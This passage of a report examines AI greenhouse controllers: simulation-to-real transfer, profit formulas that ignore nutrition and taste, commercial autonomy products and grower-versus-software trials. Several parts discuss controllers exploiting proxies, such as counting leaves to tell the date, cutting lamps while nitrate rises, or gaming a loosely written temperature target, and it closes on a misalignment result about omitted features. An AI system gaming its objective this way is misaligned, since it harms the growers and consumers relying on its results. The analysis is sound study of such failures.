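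Another approach is to vary the model's parameters during training. In the GreenLight-Gym experiments, van Laatum and colleagues randomly changed 28 crop parameters by up to 30%. Both learned controllers still made a profit at every level of variation. They did slightly better with changes of up to 10% than with none, possibly because some of the changes made the crop grow faster.

This test is milder than it sounds, because the parameters changed at every five-minute step and high and low values largely cancelled out. A change of up to 30% in either direction averages out to about 1% over a day's 288 steps, whereas a real variety that photosynthesises 20% less than expected does so all season. The controllers were also trained and tested on the same 60 days of weather, and van Laatum and colleagues call the results an upper limit.

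Varying parameters also has a more basic weakness, because it changes the numbers in the model's equations but cannot add a missing equation. If the model doesn't include disease, the simulated plants never get sick, whatever the parameters are.

Zhu and colleagues address a different omission. Most simulators give the controller the crop's exact weight, while a real greenhouse has a camera. Their simulator, LettuceVisSim, calculates each lettuce's weight, converts it into the area its leaves cover, and draws the crop from above. In a demonstration, a controller saw one small image a day and chose the light level for the next 18 hours of lighting. It had to grow lettuces to a dry weight of 15 to 17 grams in 30 days, and it reached 16.1 grams in the run shown in the paper. The reward did not include the cost of electricity.

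The images also contain a possible shortcut. Each simulated lettuce starts with three leaves and gains exactly one a day until it has 34, however well it is growing. A controller could learn to tell the date by counting leaves, which would not work on real plants because their leaves appear faster or slower depending on the conditions. The images were only 84 pixels wide, so the leaves may have been too blurred to count. Giving slow-growing plants fewer leaves and retesting the controller would show whether it uses this shortcut.

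The growth model followed most of the 12 real lettuce crops of 2022 reasonably well, but greatly overestimated VeggieMight's first crop late in the season. Zhu and colleagues suspect biological or management problems that the model does not represent. Some crops in that cycle had severe tip burn and rot, which would fit this explanation, but Zhu and colleagues do not identify the cause. They leave transferring controllers to a real crop for future work.

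### From simulation to real plants

The 2024 competition is the best public test of that transfer. The teams prepared with the university's models, and they could also test their connection to the greenhouse from mid-August and adjust their algorithms during the first 12 days after transplanting. After that, the software made the decisions, apart from the three interventions described earlier, and all six compartments made a profit.

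This is good evidence that controllers prepared largely on models can grow a crop with little human help, but weaker evidence that the models were accurate, because the teams also had horticultural experts and those 12 days of adjustment. The price ceiling also made errors matter less. Every compartment grew far more fruit per pot than the teams were paid for, so a model that overestimated the harvest by a quarter would have cost them little.

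Yu and colleagues' basil controller also went from a simulator to real plants. Its harvest was smaller partly because of a deliberate trade-off, so the shortfall does not measure the simulator's error either.

The most direct measure would be an algorithm's profit in the simulator minus its profit in the greenhouse, with the same prices and weather. Wageningen has the simulator and the 2024 weather records, but the teams kept their code private. The organisers could run this comparison on their own reference algorithm, or require future finalists to submit a predicted profit before transplanting.

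## Do these systems aim at nutrition and taste?

Wageningen University & Research presents its competition as part of the effort to feed a growing population "with healthy food". None of its four profit formulas has included a vitamin or a mineral. Two paid extra for quality, measured as sugar content in 2020 and dry matter in 2024. The other two, for cucumber and lettuce, graded the crop only by weight and visible defects.

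### Paying for sugar

In 2020, the price of a kilogram of cherry tomatoes rose with Brix, the measure of sugar in the juice. Taste depends on more than sweetness, so the organisers also calculated a flavour score from 0 (dislike) to 100 (like). The university's flavour model needs five laboratory measurements:

- Brix
- the acidity of the fruit
- the amount of juice that comes out of the fruit wall under pressure
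- the force needed to break the fruit wall, which indicates how firm it feels to chew
- the average weight of a fruit

The flavour score had no effect on the price. Hemming and colleagues found that tomatoes with a higher Brix also had a higher flavour score. This seems to support Brix as a simple proxy for taste, but part of the correlation is built in because Brix is one of the five inputs to the model that calculates the score. A panel of people tasting the 2020 fruit would have been a better test.

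The teams also had no dependable way to raise Brix. Growers generally expect a stronger nutrient solution to give sweeter tomatoes, because salt around the roots makes it harder for the plant to take up water, so less water reaches the fruit. Hemming and colleagues compared Brix at harvest with the electrical conductivity of the drain water over the previous 35 days. Conductivity rises with the amount of dissolved salt. They found no relationship in the combined data from all six compartments. Brix averaged 8.7.

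The conductivity in DIGILOG's compartment peaked in the middle of the season, probably because the algorithm had left it unmanaged for a while, and the fruit was notably sweeter about four weeks later. But other compartments had similar periods of high conductivity without any rise in Brix. The growers supplied 99 grams of nutrients per kilogram of tomatoes, almost the same as DIGILOG's 100, but their fruit was mostly low in sugar.

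The growers' rule may still hold, since most teams kept the conductivity fairly steady and the data may have covered too narrow a range to show an effect. But a controller that relied on the rule to earn a higher price could easily have failed to get one. The problem would also have been slow to detect, because laboratory results arrived every second week and gave each team only seven or eight readings during the harvest.

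DIGILOG had the highest Brix, flavour scores and prices, but came third in net profit. Harvests ranged from 12.9 to 14.4 kilograms per square metre, so DIGILOG earned at most €2.72 per kilogram, compared with €2.58 for AuTomatoes, which had the largest harvest. DIGILOG's price advantage of 5% or less could not make up for its smaller harvest and costs that were €2.57 per square metre higher.

AuTomatoes and AiCU, which took the first two places, had only average Brix over the season, but their fruit was good at the beginning, when tomato prices were highest. Concentrating on quality during that period is a sensible response to the formula, although it doesn't benefit people who buy the tomatoes in May.

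### Paying for dry matter

The 2024 premium depended on dry matter, the percentage of a fruit's weight that remains after drying. The premium started at 7% dry matter and rose linearly to its maximum at 8%. MuGrow reached 7.3% and earned a premium of about €0.06 per pot, and AgriFusion reached 7.2% and earned €0.04. The other four crops, including the winner's, were below 7% and earned no premium.

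Those two amounts imply a full premium of about €0.20 per pot. IDEAS won with 6.8%. At its density, reaching 7.3% would have added €0.03 per square metre per day, a tenth of its profit, and reaching 8% would have added €0.11. But staff dried the fruit only after the final harvest, so the controllers never received a measurement of the quantity that determined their premiums.

Watering probably explains much of the difference between the crops. The table uses figures from Maree and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from the two before it. The water figures are averages over the first 70 days.

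| Compartment | Water (ml per pot per day) | Dry matter in ripe fruit | Ripe fruit (g per pot) | Dry matter (g per pot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgriFusion | 36.5 | 7.2% | 258 | 18.6 |
| MuGrow | 50.2 | 7.3% | 252 | 18.4 |
| Reference | 55.2 | 6.6% | 275 | 18.2 |
| IDEAS | 65.8 | 6.8% | 219 | 14.9 |
| Tomatonuts | 73.6 | 6.0% | 283 | 17.0 |
| Trigger | 92.7 | 5.9% | 268 | 15.8 |

With small exceptions, crops that received more water had more watery fruit. The six crops also differed in light and temperature, so this comparison cannot prove that water was the cause, but Maree and colleagues make the same connection for the two driest compartments and suspect it for Trigger.

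Tomatonuts grew 10% more ripe fruit per pot than AgriFusion, but the fruit's dry matter content was 9% lower, so all of the extra weight was water. Because of the price ceiling, Tomatonuts gained nothing from the extra weight. If the fruit had been priced per kilogram, with no premium for dry matter, the pots with more watery fruit would have been worth more.

Dry matter is also an imperfect proxy, because it can be high in an underwatered crop as well as in a well-nourished one. MuGrow's fruit had the highest dry matter content, and Gardin described its crop as stressed by poor irrigation. The formula may therefore have slightly rewarded MuGrow for irrigating poorly.

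### How a heavier crop can be less nutritious

Suppose a hypothetical 200-gram lettuce contains 20 milligrams of vitamin C, and heavy watering adds 50 grams before harvest. The concentration falls from 10 to 8 milligrams per 100 grams. The whole head still contains as much vitamin C as before, but a 100-gram serving contains 20% less. A controller rewarded by weight is credited with 25% more lettuce.

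This is the dilution effect, and it doesn't require extra water. If a plant makes sugar and fibre faster than its roots take up iron, the iron is diluted too. Crowding can also lower quality, as it did in Karpe and colleagues' experiment.

Extra carbon dioxide speeds up photosynthesis, so it is an obvious candidate for causing dilution. In *Hidden shift of the ionome of plants exposed to elevated CO2* (2014), the mathematician Irakli Loladze combined data on 130 species and varieties and found that mineral concentrations fell by 8% on average. Dong, Gruda and colleagues looked specifically at vegetables in *Effects of Elevated CO2 on Nutritional Quality of Vegetables* (2018), which combines 1,015 observations from 57 articles:

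| Substance | Average change in concentration |
|---|---|
| Soluble sugar | +17.5% |
| Vitamin C | +9.5% |
| Calcium | +8.2% |
| Magnesium | −9.2% |
| Zinc | −9.4% |
| Protein | −9.5% |
| Iron | −16.0% |

The effect is therefore mixed. Sugar rose while iron fell, so an objective based on Brix would reward a controller for dosing carbon dioxide without measuring the loss of iron.

A higher yield can offset the loss of iron per gram. If the gas raised yield by 25% (an invented figure) and iron per gram fell by 16%, each square metre would still produce 5% more iron. Stopping the gas to protect the concentration would therefore reduce the total amount of iron produced.

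Vegetables can contain too much nitrate. Plants take it up as a source of nitrogen and use energy from photosynthesis to turn it into amino acids and protein. In dim light this conversion slows while uptake continues, so nitrate builds up in the leaves. The body can convert some of it into nitrite, which is harmful in large amounts. Scientists disagree about how much risk the nitrate in vegetables poses, but the European Union limits it. Its 2023 regulation on contaminants in food allows up to 5,000 milligrams per kilogram in fresh lettuce grown under cover, other than iceberg types, from October to March and 4,000 from April to September. The winter limit is higher because growers have trouble keeping nitrate down in low light.

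The 2022 lettuce formula included none of this. A controller that switched off the lamps for the last few days of a winter crop would have saved electricity and lost little crop weight, and any rise in nitrate would not have lowered its score. On a commercial farm, the same decision could make the crop illegal to sell. This is a reason to set a hard limit on nitrate instead of adding it to the formula as a weighted term, because a lower electricity bill cannot make up for a breach.

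A controller could meet such a limit by keeping the lamps on longer or changing the nutrient solution. *Metabolic Insights into the Anion-Anion Antagonism in Sweet Basil* examines the second approach by varying the ratio of nitrate to chloride, and describes careful management of the solution as affordable and efficient for leafy vegetables. Adding carbon dioxide may also help, since it was associated with 18% lower nitrate concentrations in Dong and colleagues' analysis.

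### The search for tastier basil

A controller could aim at flavour directly rather than rely on a good harvest to produce it. Much of the research uses basil, whose flavour comes from a mixture of volatile compounds, molecules that evaporate easily and produce its smell. The mixture varies greatly; lemon basil, for example, is rich in citral, while other varieties contain more linalool or eugenol. According to *Leveraging Controlled-Environment Agriculture to Increase Key Basil Terpenoid and Phenylpropanoid Concentrations*, indoor farms concentrate on expensive crops such as basil because the farms' own costs are high, and growers have asked for research on improving flavour.

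*Narrowband Blue and Red LED Supplements Impact Key Flavor Volatiles* reports that adding narrow bands of blue and red light changed the flavour profile of greenhouse basil regardless of the season. Such a change may not improve the taste, so setting an objective for flavour also requires asking people which basil they prefer.

The best-known attempt to automate the search for growing conditions that improve flavour is *Flavor-cyber-agriculture* (2019), by Johnson, Meyerson and colleagues. They grew basil under different lighting conditions and measured its flavour compounds. They then fitted a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts an experiment's result without running it, and used it to choose promising conditions for the next round. They reported that flavour was strongest under 24-hour light.

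That optimum is at the edge of the range, since a day cannot have more than 24 hours of light. Such a result can be genuine, but it deserves extra checking because a model fitted to few data points is often least reliable at the extremes. It also shows how an objective for flavour alone can neglect energy use, since at a given brightness, continuous light uses more electricity than any other schedule.

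PLOS ONE retracted the paper in October 2021. Its notice, *Retraction* (2021), explains that the researchers had grown only one batch of basil under each set of conditions. They took four plants from each batch but combined them before the chemical analysis, so the data could not show how much the plants varied. The journal's advisers considered the dataset too small for the paper's aims and expected the model to fit noise. Five of the six authors disagreed with the retraction and stand by their findings.

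The objection is serious for any automatic search. As with the simulated strategies described earlier, the option that scores best is often one that the measurement overrates, and the search then continues from that option. Basil might taste best under continuous light, but that experiment was too small to show this.

In April 2026, 环球网's *光伏储能、水培种植、精控品质 青年科学家各显神通* reported that the Shanghai Academy of Agricultural Sciences had built a database of light recipes for steering the aroma of strawberries. Using the database as part of an objective would still require measuring aroma and deciding how much weight to give it.

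### Contests that scored nutrition and taste

The Chinese online marketplace Pinduoduo has run a growing competition since 2020, and its goals have changed even more than Wageningen's. The goal of the first contest was to produce the most strawberries. Teams using AI and other technology grew 196% more by weight than traditional growers, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Top Chinese team takes part in Pinduoduo greenhouse competition* (2022).

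The second contest, for tomatoes, included nutrition. Pinduoduo's *Smart Agriculture Competition 2021* (2021) lists the judging criteria as quality, yield, energy and costs, the algorithm, and commercial viability. Quality covered taste, "nutritional profile" and whether the growing methods met green standards. The rules give no weights for any of these, so a team could not calculate how many kilograms of tomatoes to give up for more vitamin C. A jury can use sensible judgement to apply unweighted criteria, but a controller cannot maximise them.

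TomaGrow won a tomato-growing contest that Ridder supported. Ridder's *Algorithms beat traditional tomato growing methods* (2022), which is therefore not a neutral source, reports that the four finalists averaged about twice the traditional yield and met industry standards for high nutritional quality. If every finalist met the standard, nutrition may have had little effect on the ranking.

Another finalist, Hamato, grew tomatoes with over 50% more vitamin C, amino acids and lycopene (the red pigment) than conventional ones, according to Pandaily's *Pinduoduo Smart Agriculture Competition Winners Showcase Sustainable Precision Farming Technology*. The figure is hard to interpret because Pandaily does not identify the conventional tomatoes, and a difference in variety, rather than automated growing, could account for much of the gap.

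The next two contests grew lettuce in shipping containers. In 2023 the judges looked for high yields, good-quality lettuce and low energy use, according to TechNode's *Pinduoduo designs soil free farming event* (2023). The 2024 contest kept yield and quality but replaced energy use with the cost of building the farm, according to 看看新闻 (2024).

The fifth contest, which ended on 30 October 2026, returned to strawberries and tested taste more directly. Four teams each built an indoor farm of about 50 square metres. On 10 September, 20 judges, including farming experts and strawberry enthusiasts, tasted fruit without knowing which team had grown it. They considered texture, juiciness and flavour, then voted for the best. 中金在线's *第五届多多农研科技大赛开启首次大众评审 植物工厂草莓接受市民舌尖检验* (2026) describes the result.

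The winner was Fenyu, a pale variety grown by a China Agricultural University team called Cyber Farmers (in translation). The team's captain described Fenyu as relatively low in sweetness, with aroma as its greatest strength. It beat Yuexiu, a sweeter variety in which another team had measured a sugar content of up to 10.4 degrees. A formula based on Brix could have ranked Yuexiu higher.

One session with 20 people is a small test, and it compared teams as well as varieties. The judges also disagreed. One voted for Yuexiu because she thinks a good strawberry should be big and sweet, while another said sweetness was not enough. A single taste score would have to average these preferences, even though a shop can sell both kinds of strawberry.

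Cyber Farmers won the contest overall, with the largest harvest and first place in the public tasting, according to its university's report (王, 2026, *中国农业大学赛博农人团队卫冕第五届多多农研科技大赛冠军*). The team had planned to keep only three fruits on each flower cluster so that every strawberry would weigh at least 30 grams. It started picking on day 113 of 170, almost two months after the fastest team, and then harvested 284 kilograms in 50 days (刘, 2026, *写在草莓成熟时*).

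A team that grows its crop better than the others can evidently achieve both higher yield and better taste. But a team that is already growing well may still have to trade one for the other. After the September tasting, Cyber Farmers planned to water less to make its fruit sweeter, which usually reduces the fruit's weight somewhat.

To prevent gaming, the rules also required each team to mark 100 plants for observation and not replace them later. *拼多多这场比赛，为啥死磕一颗小草莓？* (字母榜, 2026) explains that this stopped teams from improving their results by substituting "star plants". A team could still gain by favouring the marked plants, as with the plants that Wageningen's staff valued from the middle of the table. Choosing the sample at random on the day of the test would make that harder.

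### Why nutrition is seldom in the formula

The practical obstacle is measurement. A thermometer gives a reading every five minutes, while a test for vitamins or flavour compounds usually destroys the sample and needs a laboratory. For example, the 2026 comparison *Vertical Farm Versus Glasshouse* measured 50 major volatile compounds and tested antioxidants in four varieties of basil from two growing environments. A controller could use results like these to adjust its next crop, but they would arrive too late and too rarely to guide hourly decisions.

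Brix is popular partly because it avoids most of this difficulty. A handheld instrument can measure it in seconds from a few drops of juice, although the test still destroys the tomato. A model could also estimate composition from the climate, but the 2020 results show the risk of relying on a rule that seems well established. A controller rewarded for estimated vitamin C would tend toward conditions where the estimate is too high, as with any other simulated reward.

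The other obstacle is the price, because shoppers can see that a tomato is red and taste that it is sweet, but they cannot detect its zinc. Unless the farm pays for tests and a label that shoppers trust, the more nutritious tomato sells for the same price, so a controller that maximises profit will spend nothing on zinc.

Designers could invent a price for added nutrition, but it might be tiny. A kilogram of ordinary tomatoes contains roughly 140 milligrams of vitamin C, so a 50% increase, like the one reported for Hamato, adds 70 milligrams. If a 500-milligram tablet costs five cents (an invented price), the extra vitamin C is worth 0.7 cents, while the 2020 competition valued the kilogram of tomatoes at about €2.50. Adding such a small term to the objective would hardly change any decision about heat or light.

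### Are yield and price good enough?

There is a good case for leaving nutrition out of the objective. Most people in rich countries would benefit more from eating more vegetables than from eating the same amount with slightly more iron, and a controller that lowers costs can help them do so. 看看新闻 reports that lettuce from indoor farms costs more than ten times as much as ordinary leafy greens. At that price, very few people would get the extra minerals.

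Price also partly reflects quality. People who dislike a tomato stop buying it, and a retailer can pay more for a higher Brix. Variety often affects quality more than climate does, and a person usually chooses the variety before the controller starts running. Each term added to the objective also needs a measurement and a weight, either of which can be wrong.

This argument is strongest for qualities that buyers notice. Even then, the information comes slowly, and the score for a single harvest doesn't reflect whether customers return. The argument fails for qualities that buyers cannot detect. For example, they cannot taste excess nitrate in lettuce, so the law had to limit it.

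For most farms, profit is a reasonable main goal if the farm adds a few limits on the crop's composition. It could send a random sample of each crop to a laboratory and require a minimum dry matter content, a maximum nitrate content for leafy crops, and perhaps a minimum for one or two nutrients that matter to its customers. If a sample failed, the grower would know to change the controller's settings before the next crop, though it would be too late to fix the one tested.

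## What are commercial systems told to achieve, and what may they decide alone?

Growers who buy an AI system usually still set the targets for temperature or irrigation themselves, and the software works out how to reach them. The algorithms in the competitions worked from a profit formula and also chose the climate, which is still done mostly in research greenhouses.

### How far has autonomy gone?

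According to Wageningen University & Research, Silke Hemming said in January 2025 that no grower had fully automated a crop cycle, although some already used autonomous control for single tasks such as temperature. Crop Controller, from the Dutch company Blue Radix, controls both climate and irrigation. Boerenbusiness' *Controlling greenhouses beyond human capabilities* (2026) reports that growers in seventeen countries use it. In HortiBiz's *Priva and Blue Radix bring their collaboration to a next level*, Blue Radix's chief executive, Ronald Hoek, says it is used in about 100 greenhouses.

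Growing a whole crop without a grower is still a research goal. *AGROS II*, WUR's page on a project that runs until the end of 2027, describes the fully autonomous greenhouse as a long-term aim. In the project's next trial, in 2027, software will support growers who remain in control.

The word "autonomous" also covers less than it seems to. In *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*, on an earlier trial by Dieleman, Elings and colleagues, presenter Feije de Zwart counted a greenhouse as autonomous if software controlled the climate and water and worked out how many leaves and fruits to remove. People still planted the crop, wound the stems around their wires, pruned the plants, dealt with pests and picked the cucumbers.

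Canopii, a start-up in Portland, Oregon, is developing a robotic greenhouse that grows herbs and leafy greens from seed to harvest without human intervention, according to *Canopii aims to prove small autonomous greenhouses can succeed where indoor farms failed* (Bueno, 2026). These crops are easier to automate than cucumbers because they don't need months of training and pruning.

### What do growers hand over?

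The table compares three commercial systems with a research system from Wageningen.

| System | Goal | Who sets the goal | What the software decides | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop Controller (Blue Radix) | Reach climate and irrigation targets at the lowest cost | Grower | Settings of the climate computer | Choose when to switch it on |
| Source Irrigation Control (Source.ag) | Reach targets for the dryness and salt level of the root zone | Grower | Irrigation settings, every 15 minutes | Change the targets or intervene |
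| KoPilot (Koidra) | Raise yield and energy efficiency | Koidra and its project partners | Heating, vents, fogging and carbon dioxide, and in one trial the lamps | Override it, or use it only for recommendations |
| Digital twin (Wageningen) | Maximise profit | Researchers | Heating, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide, irrigation and fruit pruning | Measure the crop and carry out the pruning |

Blue Radix says in Agriculture XPRT's *Autonomous growing technology* that its software acts only "with the grower's consent". A company adviser says in HortiBiz's *FAQ autonomous growing by Blue Radix* that the software usually calculates one strategy for the whole greenhouse but controls each section separately. Separate control matters when sections hold different varieties.

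The company's staff also monitor customers' greenhouses remotely. HortiDaily's *A human hand in artificial intelligence* describes three of these employees, all of whom have worked in greenhouses or nurseries. They check that sensors work, respond to alarms, and sometimes find a fault before the grower does. With this service, both the grower and the company's staff watch for the kind of error that stopped Trigger's irrigation in 2024.

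Source.ag's product has a narrower task. The grower chooses, for example, how much water the slabs under the plants should lose between waterings. The software predicts how much water the plants will take up and calculates when to water. It then sends the settings to the climate computer, such as one from Priva, a large Dutch supplier. Priva's equipment weighs the slabs and measures the water that drains out of them, so the software receives regular feedback on its decisions.

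Hoogendoorn, another maker of climate computers, took a similar approach after its team, AuTomatoes, won the 2020 competition. In the Hoogendoorn interview, staff said they were preparing to offer growers a ventilation control that needed only three setpoints. AuTomatoes had won by maximising a score based largely on profit, but the tools Hoogendoorn planned to sell left the choice of climate to the grower.

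Hexafarms, a company in Berlin, uses sensors and machine learning to help growers improve yield and revenue, and says it has more than 50 customers in 13 countries (Holmes, 2026, *Can computers grow better crops?*). Revenue alone would be a poor objective for a controller because it leaves out the cost of heat and light.

### Do the products work?

Most published figures come from the systems' makers. Hoek said in HortiBiz's *In conversation with... Ronald Hoek from Blue Radix* that Crop Controller had raised yields by 2% to 7% and cut energy use by 13% to 18%. He also said that a more even climate reduced the chance of mildew. Without a similar greenhouse for comparison, such gains are hard to separate from the effects of a sunny year or a better variety.

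Growers who use the system mostly describe an easier working day. A user in Mexico said in HortiBiz's *Autonomous Growing* (2023) that it helped his company reach its goals, "not changing the strategies but making them more efficient". Arie van der Giessen, a regional manager at Village Farms in Texas, said in HortiDaily's *Regaining control through autonomous growing* that growers could relax at home instead of checking the climate computer on their phones. Blue Radix supplied the HortiDaily article, so it is unlikely to include unhappy customers.

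Source.ag reports in *Source Irrigation Control* that its software ran without grower intervention on 91% of days. It also reports that the slabs were as dry as the grower wanted on 87% of days and that the salt level of the drain water was within the target range on 76%.

If all three figures cover the same days, salt was out of range on 24% of days, but growers intervened on only 9%. So on at least 15% of days, the software missed the salt target and nobody intervened. The misses may have been too small to matter, or the growers may not have noticed them. A low intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of success by itself, and it would be a worse one if a company trained its software to keep the rate low.

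### Following a climate or choosing one

A system that follows the grower's targets and a system that maximises profit can respond very differently to the same price change. In an invented example, keeping a greenhouse one degree warmer costs 6 cents per square metre per day and produces 8 cents' worth of extra fruit. Then the price of gas doubles, so the extra degree costs 12 cents.

Software that follows a temperature target keeps heating at a loss of 4 cents a day until the grower lowers the target, while software that maximises profit turns the heating down immediately.

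If the extra degree also keeps the leaves dry and prevents an average of 5 cents' worth of disease a day, it is worth 13 cents, so the grower was right to keep paying for it. But a profit-maximising controller whose crop model leaves out disease will still turn the heating down.

With target-following software, the grower has to translate "a profitable crop" into a temperature. Priva describes growers doing this by adjusting setpoints for energy prices, the weather forecast and the stage of the crop. They can also change a target because the plants look weak, without putting a price on weakness. But they have to keep making these adjustments, and one grower may be responsible for many hectares.

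Profit-maximising software uses prices and a crop model to turn the grower's goal into decisions. It can recalculate every five minutes, but a mistake in the model affects every decision and may be hard for the grower to spot.

Target-following systems can still exploit a badly written target. If a grower sets an average of 20 °C but no minimum, the cheapest way to comply may be a very cold night and a very warm afternoon. But the grower can see this on a thermometer the next morning and add a minimum. For a business that cannot afford to lose a crop, following targets is safer until crop models include disease and quality.

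### The growers won Wageningen's trial

Wageningen's AGROS project compared two profit-maximising controllers with human growers, and the growers made the most profit. *AGROS*, by Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran from January to May 2023 in three research compartments of 96 square metres. Experienced growers ran one cucumber crop. A digital twin ran the second, testing strategies on KASPRO and INTKAM before choosing one. In the third, a controller trained by reinforcement learning copied the growers for the first three weeks and then set the climate itself.

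All three had the same goal of maximizing the value of the cucumbers minus the cost of heat, electricity and carbon dioxide. The researchers set the prices at the end of 2022, during the energy crisis. Electricity cost €0.40 per kWh at peak times and €0.30 at other times, and a class A cucumber sold for €0.65. De Zwart said growing under glass would have been hopelessly unprofitable at those energy prices with a normal cucumber price, so the researchers raised the cucumber price too.

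The growers had the highest costs, but their crop produced the most fruit for the light it received. The lamps used about 0.11 kWh per mole of light, which cost 3.3 cents off-peak and 4.4 cents at peak times. Cucumbers were worth €1.73 per kilogram. The measured light use efficiencies then give the following results per mole of lamplight:

| Compartment | Light use efficiency (g/mol) | Value of fruit (cents) | Profit off-peak (cents) | Profit at peak (cents) |
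|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growers | 24.5 | 4.2 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 3.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Digital twin | 20.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

Like the earlier lamplight figures, these are averages, and they leave out the value of the lamps' heat.

The digital twin used an estimate of 21 grams per mole of light, based on earlier crops, and ran the lamps at half power during many peak hours. The growers expected 25 grams and kept the lamps on, accepting a small loss at peak times to give the plants steady conditions. The reinforcement learning controller also used a lot of light because it had trained on a simulated crop with a high efficiency.

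Both assumptions turned out to be nearly right, but the strategies may have helped make them true. The digital twin saved heat by letting the temperature drop on expensive days and making up for it one or two days later. Both automated compartments had about the same average temperature as the growers' but much larger swings, which De Zwart suggested might have lowered the light use efficiency. If so, the digital twin's low estimate came true partly because of how the twin saved heat, and nothing in the twin's records gave the team a reason to raise it.

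This is only one possible explanation. Dieleman and colleagues also mention differences in the number of fruits left on the plants, and they found that the crop under reinforcement learning coped well with the swings. The growers could make more decisions than either algorithm, including when to remove leaves from the top of the plants. The reinforcement learning controller received no information about the crop, and a fixed pruning plan limited its harvest. Each approach was tested in only one compartment, so chance may also have affected the results.

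The digital twin's objective had a more definite weakness. It weighed costs against the cucumbers it expected to harvest over the next two weeks. A cucumber took about 14 days to grow, so this covered the fruit already on the plant but gave little credit for building a stronger plant. The growers spent heavily on a vigorous crop because they expected it to pay for itself later. They harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, 27% more than the 94 in their plan, mainly because they kept more fruit on the plants in the last five or six weeks. (WUR's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* says that the harvest closely matched the plan, but the final report gives these two numbers.)

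Dieleman and colleagues call for more research on including long-term effects in both the digital twin's profit calculation and the reward for reinforcement learning. They still consider the digital twin the closest to commercial use, partly because people can follow how it makes decisions. For example, it closed the energy screen whenever sunlight in watts per square metre fell below 125 minus 8.3 times the outdoor temperature in °C. That threshold was 125 at 0 °C and 42 at 10 °C. A grower who thinks this blocks too much light can change the formula, whereas the reinforcement learning controller offered no such formula to change.

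Wageningen repeated the comparison with three more cucumber crops from January to May 2026. This time, the growers in the third greenhouse had to judge the crop from a dashboard before going inside to check. Wageningen reports that the digital twin controlled climate and water effectively and that the growers' harvest was in line with their plan. Its summary has no profit figures, so it does not show whether the digital twin has caught up.

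### Koidra's trials at a commercial grower

The AGROS trial took place in small research compartments, but Koidra tested its software at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large cucumber grower in Ontario. Koidra's founder, Kenneth Tran, led the winning teams of 2018 and 2022. The province's electricity system operator, IESO, supported the project, which cost $1,067,400. According to IESO's *Energy Efficient Autonomous Greenhouse*, the project aimed to improve energy efficiency while maintaining or increasing yield.

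*Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025) reports three trials. In each, Koidra's software controlled one zone and the company's growers controlled another. Adele Tran is from Koidra, so this is the software maker's own account.

In each of the first two trials, both in 2022, the two zones had the same dates and lamplight. In the first, the zone run by software based on growers' rules yielded 21.9 kilograms of eggplants per square metre, 28.5% more than the 17.1 in the growers' zone. In the second, the zone run by a reinforcement learning system yielded 15.9 kilograms of mini cucumbers, 16% more than the growers' 13.7. These differences are large, but each comes from a single pair of zones. Swapping the zones and repeating the trial would have shown whether one zone was simply a better place to grow.

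Koidra's software had less control than its designers expected. In the first trial, it planned the climate around its own lighting schedule, while staff ran the lamps on a different one. Koidra then changed the software to detect others' decisions and adapt to them. The climate computer also had no direct connection for outside programs, so the software had to read numbers off the screen and enter settings the way a person would.

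The third trial was the first in which the software also controlled the lamps. For business reasons, Great Lakes Greenhouses planted the software's crop about three weeks after the growers' crop, in November 2024 instead of October. It therefore received less than half as much sunlight. Whether the software did better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Growers | Software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
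| Cucumbers (kg/m²) | 8.69 | 7.55 | −13% |
| Cucumbers per mole of lamplight (g) | 26.8 | 22.3 | −17% |
| Cucumbers per mole of all light (g) | 10.2 | 13.2 | +29% |

A separate evaluation of the project assessed electricity use by comparing the harvest with the energy used for lighting, which is close to the measure in the second row. Tran objects that this comparison ignores the sunlight the growers' crop received, and prefers the measure in the third row.

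The objection is fair, but the third measure is also biased. The growers' crop was youngest in October, when the sun was stronger, and small plants let much of the light fall on the floor, which lowers the harvest per mole however well the growers manage the crop. Plants also tend to use light more efficiently when they have less of it. The trial therefore cannot show which zone used electricity better.

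The heating result has a similar problem. During the 39 days when both crops were growing, the software's zone used 21% less heat at almost the same temperature. According to the evaluation, this comparison is questionable because the plants were at different stages of growth. Tran replies that the temperatures were nearly identical. But younger plants also release less water vapour, so their greenhouse needs less venting and less heat to stay dry, and some of the saving may have come from the age of the crop.

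Tran credits the software's results to keeping the vents more closed, which retained heat and carbon dioxide. A simulator that leaves out disease overrates this strategy. Koidra saw no outbreak of pests or disease that it could attribute to damp air, and suggests that cold, dry winter air and the drying effect of the heating protected the crop. The strategy was mild, with vents open 3.1% on average, compared with 3.4% in the growers' zone. One winter crop is also not enough to show that it is safe in a damp autumn.

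Koidra first trained the reinforcement learning system to imitate the rule-based one, then added limits based on biology and growers' experience, so that the crop's health did not depend on the reward alone. These limits were a sensible precaution because the software had little direct information about the plants.

Tran recommends agreeing on the measures of success while designing a trial and, if the design changes, settling new ones before the trial ends. Settling them before anyone sees a harvest would be better, because the choice of measure can determine the winner.

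### Yield per square metre

Makers of indoor farms often advertise how much they can grow in a small space. Bueno reports that Canopii's greenhouse is about the size of a basketball court and can produce up to 40,000 pounds of greens a year, or roughly 40 kilograms per square metre.

Yield per square metre is a useful measure where land is scarce, but a risky goal for a farm that pays for electric light. Suppose each layer of a vertical farm produces €10 worth of lettuce per square metre per crop and needs 50 kWh of electricity. At €0.15 per kWh, the electricity costs €7.50 and leaves €2.50 for everything else. A farm that maximises yield per square metre of floor will stack as many layers as it can. Ten layers leave €25 per square metre of floor. If electricity rises to €0.25 per kWh, each layer loses €2.50 and the ten layers lose €25, although the yield is unchanged.

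Several well-known vertical farming companies have collapsed, and Canopii presents its smaller greenhouse as a way to grow indoors with less capital. Blaming those failures on the choice of goal would require evidence that the companies pursued yield at the expense of profit. High debts, low lettuce prices or expensive equipment could also make a farm fail even if its managers had the right goal.

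## Does theory explain these faults, and do other physical systems show them?

The 2024 competition rewarded fruit but not stem quality, and the winning crop had plenty of fruit on thin, unstable stems. A mathematical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) predicts this pattern under certain conditions. If an objective includes only some of the features a person values, and all the features compete for the same limited resources, a thorough optimiser pushes the omitted features as low as they can go.

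### Why omitted features suffer

The proof is short:

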